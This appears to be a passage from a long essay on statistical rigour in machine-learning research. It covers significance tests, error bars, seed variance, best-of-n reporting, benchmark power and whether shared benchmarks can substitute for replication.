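In the 2024 version of the NeurIPS checklist, reprinted in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), the question about error bars also allows for "other appropriate information about the statistical significance of the experiments". Authors may answer yes if they give error bars, intervals or tests for their main claims, so a yes doesn't require a test. They may also answer no. *SHARP* (2025), a paper on generating practice problems for reasoning models, answers "No" and explains that the main tables contain only scores. *Structured Masked Diffusion for Shared-Codebook Unsourced Random Access Decoding* (2026) also answers "No". In 2019, the checklist's first year, authors judged that error bars did not apply to their results in 36% of submissions, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

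Recent surveys of two subfields had results similar to those from 2017. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. More than 80% printed the best score in bold, but only 13% of the papers on classifying images and 10% of those on outlining organs or tumours used significance tests.

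The older and newer surveys cover different subfields and count different things, so they cannot be combined into one trend, but formal comparison was still rare in both recent surveys. The effect of the checklists is also unclear. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 conference papers and found that documentation was already improving before the checklists arrived, but it did not count error bars or tests.

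Even when papers include error bars, these cannot correct a comparison with a weak baseline, because they show only how precisely the badly tuned baseline's score was measured. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract the results of 885 papers on graph learning, which is machine learning on networks of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method scored significantly worse than an earlier paper had reported for it.

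### Why researchers skip the test

Many machine-learning researchers are trying to build something. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, calls this "benchmark-driven engineering", in which the product is a system and success means a higher score. An engineer choosing a photograph classifier wants to know which one works best, and a p-value adds little to that. Bajgar and colleagues add that companies often train several copies of a network and deploy the best one, so they have little interest in the average copy, which is what most statistical methods compare.

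This would justify reporting the best score if everyone trained the same number of copies. But if scores follow a bell curve, the best of five copies will on average score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten 1.54. A laboratory can therefore raise its reported score by training more copies. Bajgar and colleagues propose that researchers report the expected best score for a stated number of copies, estimated from a larger number. For example, a team might train 20 copies and use their scores to estimate the expected best of five.

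Repeated training is also expensive. A researcher can fill in one cell of a table with a single run, but a test that accounts for variation between random seeds needs many. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), estimates that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about a hundred runs per method. Bajgar and colleagues suspect that researchers would rather spend the money on tuning their own model. For the largest models, even a second run may be too expensive.

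Computing time does not explain the lack of hypothesis tests in machine-translation papers, though, because the usual tests there need no retraining. In a paired bootstrap, the researcher draws a new test set from the existing sentences, with repeats allowed, and scores both programs on it. After a thousand draws, the researcher counts how often the better program keeps its lead. This takes almost no computing time, although it ignores how much the scores depend on the random seed used in training.

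Some gains were once too large to need a significance test. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Neural networks took over machine translation around 2016, and a run of big improvements may be why researchers in that field stopped testing for significance at about that time.

Even a big gap can mislead. Marie and colleagues took the output of one of the best Japanese-to-English systems in a 2020 contest and replaced a single sentence with one token (a word or piece of a word) repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7. Translation researchers commonly treat a gap of one point as an improvement, but here every other sentence was identical, and a bootstrap test correctly found no significant difference. Many gains are now small. In the medical-imaging papers on classification,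 the median lead in accuracy was one percentage point. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes papers on searching and sorting text that claimed wins of 0.008 to 0.0173 without reporting results for other seeds.

Reviewers also reward tables that show a method beating its rivals. Bajgar and colleagues thought that reviewers did not seem to require sound statistics and might favour high scores. Preetum Nakkiran and Mikhail Belkin complained in 2022 that reviewers of purely experimental papers often ask for a better result on some application. If these complaints are right, a researcher with spare computing time has much more reason to add another benchmark than to repeat one. But the complaints come from frustrated authors, and figures on why papers are rejected would make them more convincing. An anonymous reviewer of a later paper on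 the subject suggested that conferences start collecting such figures.

### Exploratory work presented as confirmatory

*Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field has a more basic problem than missing tests. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, while exploratory research looks for patterns that suggest hypotheses. The paper argues that most machine-learning experiments are exploratory but that researchers present them as confirmatory.

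The imaginary paper about the photograph classifier illustrates Herrmann and colleagues' point. Its inventors try many versions of the new layer and drop the ones that fail. The same trial and error produces both the method and the evidence in the final table, but the table looks like a test that the method has passed. A significance test at this stage would not help much, because the p-value would not account for the earlier attempts. Herrmann and colleagues also cite a study of methods for predicting how long patients survive. The researchers in that study could move any method, even a simple baseline, to almost any rank by varying the datasets, the measures and the way they combined results.

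Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, describe what a confirmatory study of a method would involve. Researchers would state a hypothesis about an existing method, write down the whole plan beforehand, and use data that had not helped suggest the hypothesis. They would also justify the number of datasets and guard against bias from their own preferences. A statistical test is not enough to make a study confirmatory, and it is not always necessary.

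By this standard, a paper that introduces a method can hardly ever confirm that the method is better than its rivals. Nobody yet knows enough about the method to plan a demanding test. Its inventors know it better than they know those rivals, and they have probably already seen results on the datasets they use to evaluate it. Lange and colleagues call a finding "pseudo-confirmatory" when authors present it as confirmed although it came from exploration.

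Lange and colleagues also surveyed 115 articles on statistical methods from two biostatistics journals. In 106 of these, the authors evaluated a method they had proposed in the same article. Only one article stated explicit hypotheses. Many authors described their results as "expected", so they evidently had predictions they had not written down. Even professional statisticians seldom test hypotheses about their own methods. Lange and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 677 statistical articles with simulation studies, which found that 99.9% presented the results only in graphs and tables.

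The two papers share three authors, so they do not independently support each other. Lange and colleagues admit that they cannot say for certain how much of the literature is exploratory. Benchmarks also limit authors' choices somewhat, because benchmark makers fix the data and the scoring rule before the authors begin. But authors still choose which benchmarks to report, and they often report few. Lange and colleagues cite a survey of 103 machine-learning papers, more than 65% of which used three datasets or fewer.

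None of these researchers considers exploration inferior. Herrmann and colleagues want more of it, including experiments that aim to explain a method's behaviour without improving any score. They also want "neutral" comparisons of existing methods, run by people who know all the methods about equally well.

### A headline result rewritten as a hypothesis

The headline claim of an imaginary paper might be "Our new layer achieves state-of-the-art accuracy of 95.3%." A testable version might be "On the photograph collections in a named public archive, adding the new layer to an otherwise identical network raises accuracy by at least 0.2 percentage points on average."

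| | Headline | Testable hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Population of tasks | One benchmark | Every collection in the archive with at least 20,000 training photographs |
| Comparison | New method against the previous best | The same network with and without the layer, with 50 tuning attempts for each |
| Size of gain | Anything above zero | At least 0.2 points on average |
| Refuting result | Only a failed reproduction | A 95% confidence interval for the average gain that lies entirely below 0.2 points |

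To test this, another team could draw 20 collections at random from the archive, excluding any the inventors had used. If the interval for the average gain ran from 0.3 to 0.6 points, the hypothesis would survive. An interval from −0.1 to 0.1 would refute it. An interval from 0 to 0.4 would be inconclusive, and the team would need more collections.

Even on the original benchmark, the new comparison would shrink the gain from 0.5 points to 0.4, because the network without the layer already beat the previous best.

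Standard statistical tests assume a random sample from a defined population, but nobody has defined the population of datasets to which most machine-learning claims apply, and researchers use whatever datasets exist. Herrmann and colleagues consider this problem especially hard. Researchers can deal with it by naming an archive as the population and drawing from it at random, but their conclusion then holds only for that archive, which is not a random sample of the world's photographs.

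All this takes far more computation than the original table. Testing two versions of the network on 20 datasets, with 50 tuning attempts each time, requires 2,000 training runs, before anyone repeats a run with a different seed. That may be manageable for a small image classifier, but it is infeasible for a large language model. Such testing makes more sense as a follow-up for methods that many people want to use than as a requirement for every new idea.

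### The case against importing significance tests

Psychologists used hypothesis tests all along, and their field still had a replication crisis. Herrmann and colleagues blame much of it on "statistical rituals", the mechanical use of tests without considering whether their assumptions hold. They object to conferences that simply ask authors whether they ran a test, because a test cannot fix a badly designed comparison.

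Some machine-learning researchers already run many significance tests, but not all of them correct for the number. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) covers 101 studies of programs that predict which parts of a piece of software contain bugs. Forty-six of the studies used significance tests, with a median of 24 tests per study and a maximum of 704. Only 28 of those 46 adjusted their significance threshold for the number of tests. If 24 independent tests compared methods that were equally good, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 71%.

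Another objection is that the usual test assumes two methods perform exactly equally well, which is almost never true. With enough test photographs, a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point becomes statistically significant, just as the small correlations Meehl called crud do in a large psychology study. A test with too few photographs can miss a useful improvement. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which presents software for comparing language programs, therefore distinguishes statistical from practical significance and recommends also estimating the size of the difference and the power of the test.

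Király and colleagues anticipated this argument. They accept that researchers often misuse significance tests, but rightly argue that this does not excuse leaving out quantitative comparison altogether. Dropping the tests would not have revealed psychologists' undisclosed analyses. A table of scores without tests can hide just as many attempts, and it gives the reader less information.

Researchers disagree over whether hypothesis tests should be routine. Marie and colleagues recommend them for translation research as one of the most useful checks for the effort involved. Herrmann and colleagues cite that advice as an example of what they oppose, although they do not reject testing in general and want neutral comparisons to include measures of uncertainty. Their caution seems justified for papers that introduce a method. A test such as the paired bootstrap can show that a lead probably does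 not depend on a few lucky sentences, which is worth knowing, but readers could easily mistake this for confirmation that the method is better.

### Other ways to compare methods

The simplest alternative is to report the size of the gain with an interval around it. "The layer adds 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.7" is more useful to an engineer than "p = 0.01", because it shows that the gain could be as small as 0.1, which may not be worth the extra computation. But the method used to calculate the interval has to suit the data. Sam Bowyer and colleagues argue in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) that the usual formula fails on many language-model benchmarks because it assumes a large number of independent questions. If a model answers all 50 questions on a small benchmark correctly, the formula gives an interval from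 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

Researchers can also use intervals to show that two methods are practically the same. An ordinary significance test cannot do this, because a p-value above 0.05 may only mean that the experiment was too small. In equivalence testing, researchers first decide how small a difference would not matter, say 0.2 points either way, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Drug researchers use this approach to compare versions of a medicine, and *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) applies it to machine learning. Equivalence testing would suit a claim that a cheaper method is as good as an expensive one.

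Bayesian methods start with a judgement about which values are plausible and update it with the data. For the model with 50 correct answers out of 50, starting with every accuracy equally likely gives a 95% interval from about 93% to almost 100%. Bayesian methods can also give the probability that the new method is no better than the old one, which a p-value cannot.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this probability for published medical-imaging results from the size of the lead, the number of test images and how much competing models overlap in the images they get right. Papers seldom report this overlap, so the team had to estimate it from other data. They note that when the initial judgement favours no value, the Bayesian formula is close to the ordinary one and differs mainly in interpretation. The results would differ more if researchers began with what they already know, for instance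 that newly announced gains often shrink, but they would then have to agree on how much shrinkage to expect. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022) recommends Bayesian estimates of effect size but warns that researchers must also specify a plausible statistical model of how the scores arise.

Diaz-Rodriguez would rather have researchers find out why a method works than measure how much better it is, which is what intervals, equivalence tests and Bayesian estimates do. Researchers would state an idea about the mechanism, derive a "signature" (a pattern that should appear if the idea is right), and design an experiment to look for it. One of Diaz-Rodriguez's examples is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures and their labels. If mixup works by making the network behave smoothly between training examples, the network's output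 should change in a nearly straight line as one picture gradually turns into another. Researchers can check this directly on a small network without having to beat an existing score.

For the imaginary paper, this approach would mean asking how the layer helps. Suppose its inventors believe it lets the network connect distant parts of a photograph. Then the layer should help most with objects that fill the frame and hardly at all with objects that fit into one corner. Extra tuning or better cropping would probably not produce that pattern, so finding it would be better evidence for the inventors' explanation than another half point of accuracy.

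Diaz-Rodriguez accepts approximate patterns with some exceptions, such as a quantity that is "usually increasing". This is a weakness, because such a loose prediction is open to the same complaint as psychology's directional hypotheses. Researchers would still have to decide in advance how strong the pattern must be and which result would count against the idea.

Some machine-learning papers already test hypotheses. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) examines an apparent advantage of giving memory to programs that learn to act in small grid-shaped worlds. The plan was preregistered, and every design ran with the same 30 seeds, so each comparison was between matched runs. The calculation of how many runs were needed treats seeds, maps and the randomness of each attempt as separate sources of variation. When designs are compared only on the maps in the experiment, map difficulty cancels out because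 it affects every design equally, but a claim about how well a design will score on new maps has to allow for differences in their difficulty.

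## Are the reported gains larger than chance?

Repeating the whole study of the new photograph classifier would produce slightly different scores, and the half-point lead might shrink or disappear. Several sources of chance affect a score, and measuring each one requires a different kind of repetition.

| Source of variation | What would change in a repeat |
|---|---|
| Test items | A new sample of photographs contains more or fewer hard ones |
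| Seed | The network starts from other random values and sees its training photographs in another order |
| Data split | Other photographs go into the training set and the test set |
| Hyperparameter search | The search settles on slightly better or worse settings |
| Prompt and sampling settings | A language model reads the question in other words, or gives another answer to the same words |

An error bar covers only the factors that the researchers varied. If they retrain a network with five seeds but always test it on the same photographs, the error bar doesn't reflect how much the score would change with different photographs.

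### The luck of the questions

A model that answers 80% of 500 questions correctly might get 78% or 82% on another 500 of the same kind. The standard error is roughly the typical gap between the score on such a sample and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, the formula is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

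If a second model with similar accuracy takes a separate test of 500 questions, both scores are uncertain:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

This gives 2.5 points, so one model would have to lead by about 5 points for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level.

Usually both models answer the same questions, which helps, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the gap. If the models disagree in this way on a share d of the questions, and their scores differ by g, then:

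standard error of the paired difference = √((d − g²) / n)

The g² is normally too small to matter. With disagreement on 10% of 500 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points.

Suppose the old model gets 400 of 500 questions right and the new one gets 408, a gain of 1.6 points. The new model alone gets 29 questions right, and the old model alone gets 21. If the models were equally good, each of these 50 questions would be like a coin flip, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 32% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −1.2 to 4.4 points. The new model may well be better, but this result is weak evidence that it is.

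Assuming disagreement on only 10% of the questions is also rather optimistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single model's score. For two models scoring near 80%, the standard error of the difference would then be about 1.8 points, which corresponds to disagreement on 16% of the questions.

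| Two models near 80% on 500 questions | Share on which they disagree | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors, or separate tests | 32% | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Typical pair, by Wang's rule | 16% | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Very similar models | 10% | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |

These are realistic sizes. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether AI agents can fix real software bugs, has exactly 500 tasks.

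The formulas also require the questions to be independent, and on many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated that a real model's standard error on DROP was 0.44 points if the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages.

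Since benchmarks are rarely random samples, a model's score on somebody else's questions may differ by more than even the corrected standard error suggests.

### Benchmarks too small for the gains

Researchers can use the same arithmetic before an experiment to check whether a benchmark is large enough. In the worked example, they would need about 3,000 questions, six times as many as the benchmark has, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.6 points. In Miller's own example, which uses somewhat different assumptions, detecting a gain of 3 points takes 969 questions.

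Card and colleagues applied this reasoning to GLUE, a collection of language tests that researchers used heavily in the late 2010s. They collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers and estimated how often the best models agreed with one another. They used this to calculate the smallest gain each test could detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average gain papers had claimed over their baselines.

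| Test | Items | Detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 (mood of film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 9,796 | 0.67 points | 0.97 points |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

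The typical claimed gain was well below what the three smallest tests could reliably detect, while the larger tests were adequate. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons had enough statistical power. They predicted that figure with a statistical model because most of the papers reported no significance test and the original outputs were not available.

If authors publish only when their method wins, small test sets will also exaggerate the gains, just as small studies exaggerated the accuracy of the 60% coin guesser. Card and colleagues suggested expanding or retiring MRPC and SST-2.

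Experiments with human judges were often even smaller. Of 117 comparisons from a 2019 language conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer. Simulations by Card and colleagues suggest that a typical study of that size, with three judges per item, could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more.

### The luck of training

The half-point lead of the imaginary photograph classifier looks fairly solid by the standards of the last two sections. With 10,000 photographs and disagreement on 4% of them, the standard error is 0.2 points, so the lead is 2.5 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.01. But this test compares two trained networks, while the paper's claim is about a method, which could have produced many other networks. Suppose the method's scores across random seeds have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Two runs of the same method would then differ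 by at least half a point nearly half the time.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each kind of luck affects benchmark results. They used five tasks, including recognising objects in photographs, judging the mood of sentences and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of variation in training, they ran 200 repeats, changing only that source. To measure luck in tuning, they repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times with each search method.

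Resampling the data contributed the most variance. The network's random starting values, which researchers most often vary when they vary anything, generally contributed less than half as much. Hyperparameter search contributed about as much as the starting values. A paper that averages over several seeds, all with the same data split and tuned settings, can therefore miss most of the variation. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next on these tasks.

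They recommend changing as many things as possible between runs, because ten runs on the same data split share the chance effects of that split, and averaging cannot remove them. Tuning afresh for every run would be ideal but would take a great deal of computation. They found that tuning once and varying everything else came close to the ideal with one fifty-first of the computation.

Bajgar and colleagues had found variation of a similar size when only the random seed changed. They trained one image classifier 74 times and one reading-comprehension model 370 times. The middle half of the image classifier's scores spanned 0.98 points, and the median gap between successive published results on the same benchmark was 0.86 points. The corresponding figures for the reading-comprehension model were 1.20 and 1.15 points.

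### The best of ten runs

So far the luck could favour either method, but running a method several times and reporting the best result biases the comparison in its favour. With a seed standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten runs is on average 0.77 points (1.54 standard deviations) above the mean, which is more than the imaginary classifier's lead.

The new method keeps an advantage of about 0.2 points from chance alone if the baseline's score is the best of only five runs, and the full 0.77 points if the baseline's score comes from a single run. The same arithmetic applies when a company submits only the best of many models to a leaderboard.

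This calculation assumes that the researchers pick the winner by its test score. If they pick it by its score on separate validation data, the inflation is multiplied by the correlation between the two scores. Bajgar and colleagues found correlations of 0.10 and 0.18 when only the seed varied, which would cut the inflation from 0.77 points to roughly 0.1.

When they also varied the hyperparameters, the correlation rose to 0.83, because some settings really were better than others. The reading model's expected test score rose from 61.3% with one attempt to 63.3% with the best of five. That improvement is real, but it comes from the search rather than the model's design. A rival given only one attempt would look two points worse for that reason alone.

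The Beatles study is a well-known example of this problem in psychology. A psychologist who runs 20 independent tests of nonexistent effects at a significance threshold of 0.05 has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The psychologist has a 36% chance of finding nothing, whereas the best of ten runs almost always beats the method's true average. But the machine-learning error grows slowly with the number of runs. The best of 100 runs is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.25 points in this example. Picking lucky seeds could easily account for a half-point gain, but not for the ten-point gains sometimes reported on benchmarks.

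### Ten identical runs and 100 more

The effect of the random seed first became notorious in reinforcement learning, where chance events early in training affect what a program experiences later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much (p = 0.0016) that a reader would have taken them for results from two different algorithms.

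Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a few extreme splits are unsurprising. The experiment shows how far luck can mislead but doesn't measure how often it does. Still, five runs were a lot at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers averaged only their best few runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known code collections included a program for finding the best seed.

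Henderson and colleagues also ran three published implementations of one algorithm on HalfCheetah with the same size of network. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205, a difference that more seeds would not have removed. Researchers who use that algorithm as a baseline can make their own method look good by downloading a low-scoring implementation.

Four years later, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured the problem on a much larger scale. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small groups from these runs to see what a paper with only three or five runs might have reported. Researchers usually summarised results on this benchmark by the median score across games, and Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median needed 50 to 100 runs. The published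 medians ranked the algorithm OTR above DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better.

Part of the confusion came from inconsistent scoring. Researchers usually reported a program's performance at the end of training, but the published result for an algorithm called CURL was a maximum. That result put CURL ahead of DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out far ahead of CURL.

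Requiring 100 runs would be impractical, because five runs on the full set of more than 50 Atari games already took over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the interquartile mean, a summary that is stable with fewer runs. It drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. They advise reporting it with a confidence interval rather than a significance test, because readers often misinterpret significance tests.

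They also looked at claims that a method improved on an older one on Procgen, a set of 16 games. For each claim, they estimated the probability that the newer method would beat the older one in a single run of a randomly chosen game. This probability was only 50–70% for a number of claims, and 40–50% for one. A method that wins 60% of the time may still be a real but modest improvement, because it can lose on some games and be better on average.

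### Fifteen optimisers and an argument about chance

That distinction was at the centre of a dispute about optimisers, the rules for adjusting a network's parameters during training. Researchers had proposed more than a hundred, usually with a table showing that the new one was better. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) compared 15 of the most popular on eight tasks. They gave each the same four tuning budgets and four schedules for changing the learning rate, and repeated the best settings with ten random seeds, for 53,760 runs in total.

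No optimiser was clearly best, and the rankings changed from task to task. Newer optimisers did not consistently beat Adam, an established favourite. A researcher with a new problem could do about as well by trying several optimisers with their default settings as by carefully tuning one.

An essay on an online forum cited these results as evidence of a replication crisis in machine learning. Its author argued that the optimisers' inventors had claimed significant improvements, yet untuned competitors could beat most of the optimisers on the five tasks shown. A commenter objected that some defeats should be expected by chance. A new method that really is better than an old one by one standard deviation of the scores would still lose about 24% of individual comparisons.

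The essay's author replied that each optimiser had lost to several competitors, which was much less likely. That depends on what "several" means. If the better method faces four independent rivals, all equally good, the chance that all four beat it is about 5%. But the chance that at least one beats it is about 51%, and higher with 14 rivals. So we should expect a table in which every optimiser loses to at least one rival, even if some of them are real improvements.

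The commenter's objection refutes the essay's argument but applies less strongly to the study. Schmidt and colleagues looked for a consistent advantage across tasks and did not find one, which is a better test than counting defeats. They could have missed a small average advantage, so they did not show that the optimisers are equally good. Their result is mainly evidence against the larger and more general improvements that papers had claimed.

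### When the model itself gives different answers

An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same photograph. A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, so it may solve a problem on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Miller and Wang both split the resulting uncertainty into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n

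Increasing K, the number of times the model answers each question, reduces only the part of the variance that comes from differences among its answers to the same question. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

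Miller advises against trying to avoid the problem by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Suppose a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it may get the first right every time and the second wrong every time. Its answers to each question stop varying, but its scores differ more from one question to another. On a programming benchmark, Wang found that changing the temperature shifted uncertainty between these two sources and left the total unchanged.

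Wang found that in paired comparisons, where language models answer the same questions, the variation between repeated answers to a question usually exceeds the variation between questions. Bouthillier and colleagues had found that data was the largest source of variation, but they studied single scores of models that mostly give fixed answers. Pairing removes much of the chance variation due to the questions. Most of the rest comes from the answers, and researchers can reduce it by collecting more answers to each question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

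The saving matters for agents, which carry out long tasks and are expensive to test. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model during training. With one attempt per bug, the better version led by 1.7 standard errors, which is inconclusive. After averaging over five successive stages of training, it led by 3.5 standard errors.

However, repeated attempts cannot make up for having very few tasks. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line, has fewer than 100 tasks, and Wang criticises its makers for calculating error bars only from repeated runs. If an agent completes half of 100 tasks, the standard error for a single run is 5 percentage points. Wang allows one exception, which is that nobody would complain about a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But most agent benchmarks consist of tasks that current systems complete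 some of the time, and ordinary statistics apply to those.

Most error bars also leave out the variation that comes from the choice of prompt and of the model that grades the answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Solomon Messing found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

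### Reasoning models on a 30-question exam

In early 2025, many groups published methods for making small language models better at mathematics, and often tested them on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam with 30 questions. One more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many of these models under common conditions, with ten seeds for each of the small exams.

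They first showed how much scores depend on test conditions. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model with the same settings on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2% with one piece of testing software and 17.7% with another. A team that compares its own result with a number from another paper can therefore see a gain that comes entirely from different test conditions.

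Many of the new methods applied reinforcement learning to a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. In the retest, the original small model scored 28.7% on the 2024 exam, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. Three Open-RS models, whose makers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that most of the reinforcement-learning methods had not significantly improved this model.

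A few of these verdicts are debatable. A model called STILL-3 averaged 34.7%, six points above the original. With ten runs of each model, the standard error from seeds alone is about 2.3 points, so the lead would normally count as significant. But every run used the same 30 questions, and Wang objects to error bars calculated that way. On the 30 new questions in the 2025 exam, STILL-3's lead fell to 1.7 points.

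Other gains persisted when the exam changed. DeepScaleR, another reinforcement-learning model, scored 8.3 points higher than the original on the 2024 exam and 8.0 points higher on the 2025 exam. Reinforcement learning also clearly improved some models that had not already learned from a stronger one. The most dependable method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions written by a larger model. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored about 18 points higher than its starting model on the 2024 exam and nearly 19 points higher on the 2025 exam.

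## Can a shared benchmark take the place of replication?

OpenThinker's gain held up on a second exam with new questions. Most machine-learning results never get this kind of check, since researchers seldom collect new data to test an old benchmark score. Defenders of the field argue that they seldom need to, because a shared benchmark provides much of what replication provides in psychology. Anyone can rerun the comparison, and the people who make a claim do not control the test.

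### A test that somebody else sets

The use of shared benchmarks grew out of AI researchers' failure to deliver what they had promised. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) cites the episode as typical of a period when researchers promised to solve such problems within months or years and never came close.

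By the 1980s the American defence research agency DARPA, which had paid for much of this work, wanted proof of progress. Charles Wayne, a programme manager there, had the national standards institute produce shared speech recordings, and he judged speech-recognition projects by their scores on them. An early dataset, TIMIT, contained ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. *Datasets*, a chapter in a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, repeats a colleague's recollection that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

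The result is now known as the common task method. Organisers publish training data, hold back a test set, fix a scoring rule and let anyone compete. In the Netflix Prize, a famous example that ran from 2006 to 2009, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings and kept about three million secret. It used half of the secret ratings for a running leaderboard and the other half to pick the winner of the million-dollar prize. More than 5,000 teams submitted 44,014 sets of predictions. The contest made the reputation of matrix factorisation, a technique other researchers had proposed for recommending films in 1998. It had not been obvious that the technique beat its rivals until the leaderboard results came in.

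The common task method would have stopped the Beatles study. The organisers would have chosen the outcome measure and the number of students in advance. A contestant could still have tried many analyses on the training data, including adjusting for the father's age. But an adjustment that worked there by luck would have been no use on students whose data the contestant had never seen.

A shared benchmark also makes checking other people's results part of ordinary research. A machine-learning researcher who hopes to beat the best method can often start by running its code, while a psychologist has to set aside months to repeat a colleague's experiment.

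### Frictionless reproducibility

The most ambitious version of this argument comes from a statistician at Stanford. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, describes a state of "frictionless reproducibility", in which a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. It requires shared data, code that others can rerun exactly, and a challenge with a public leaderboard. If one of the three is missing, the process stalls:

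| Missing part | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | An exploratory analysis with open data and code | Others can check it, but no agreed task attracts them |
| Code | The Netflix Prize | Others cannot inspect the winning method or build on it |
| Data | Medical research on private patient records | Nobody can compare methods on the same cases |

Donoho does not think competition alone is enough. If the contestants keep their code secret, the winning entry may be a set of arbitrary tweaks that came first by chance, and nobody will be able to tell.

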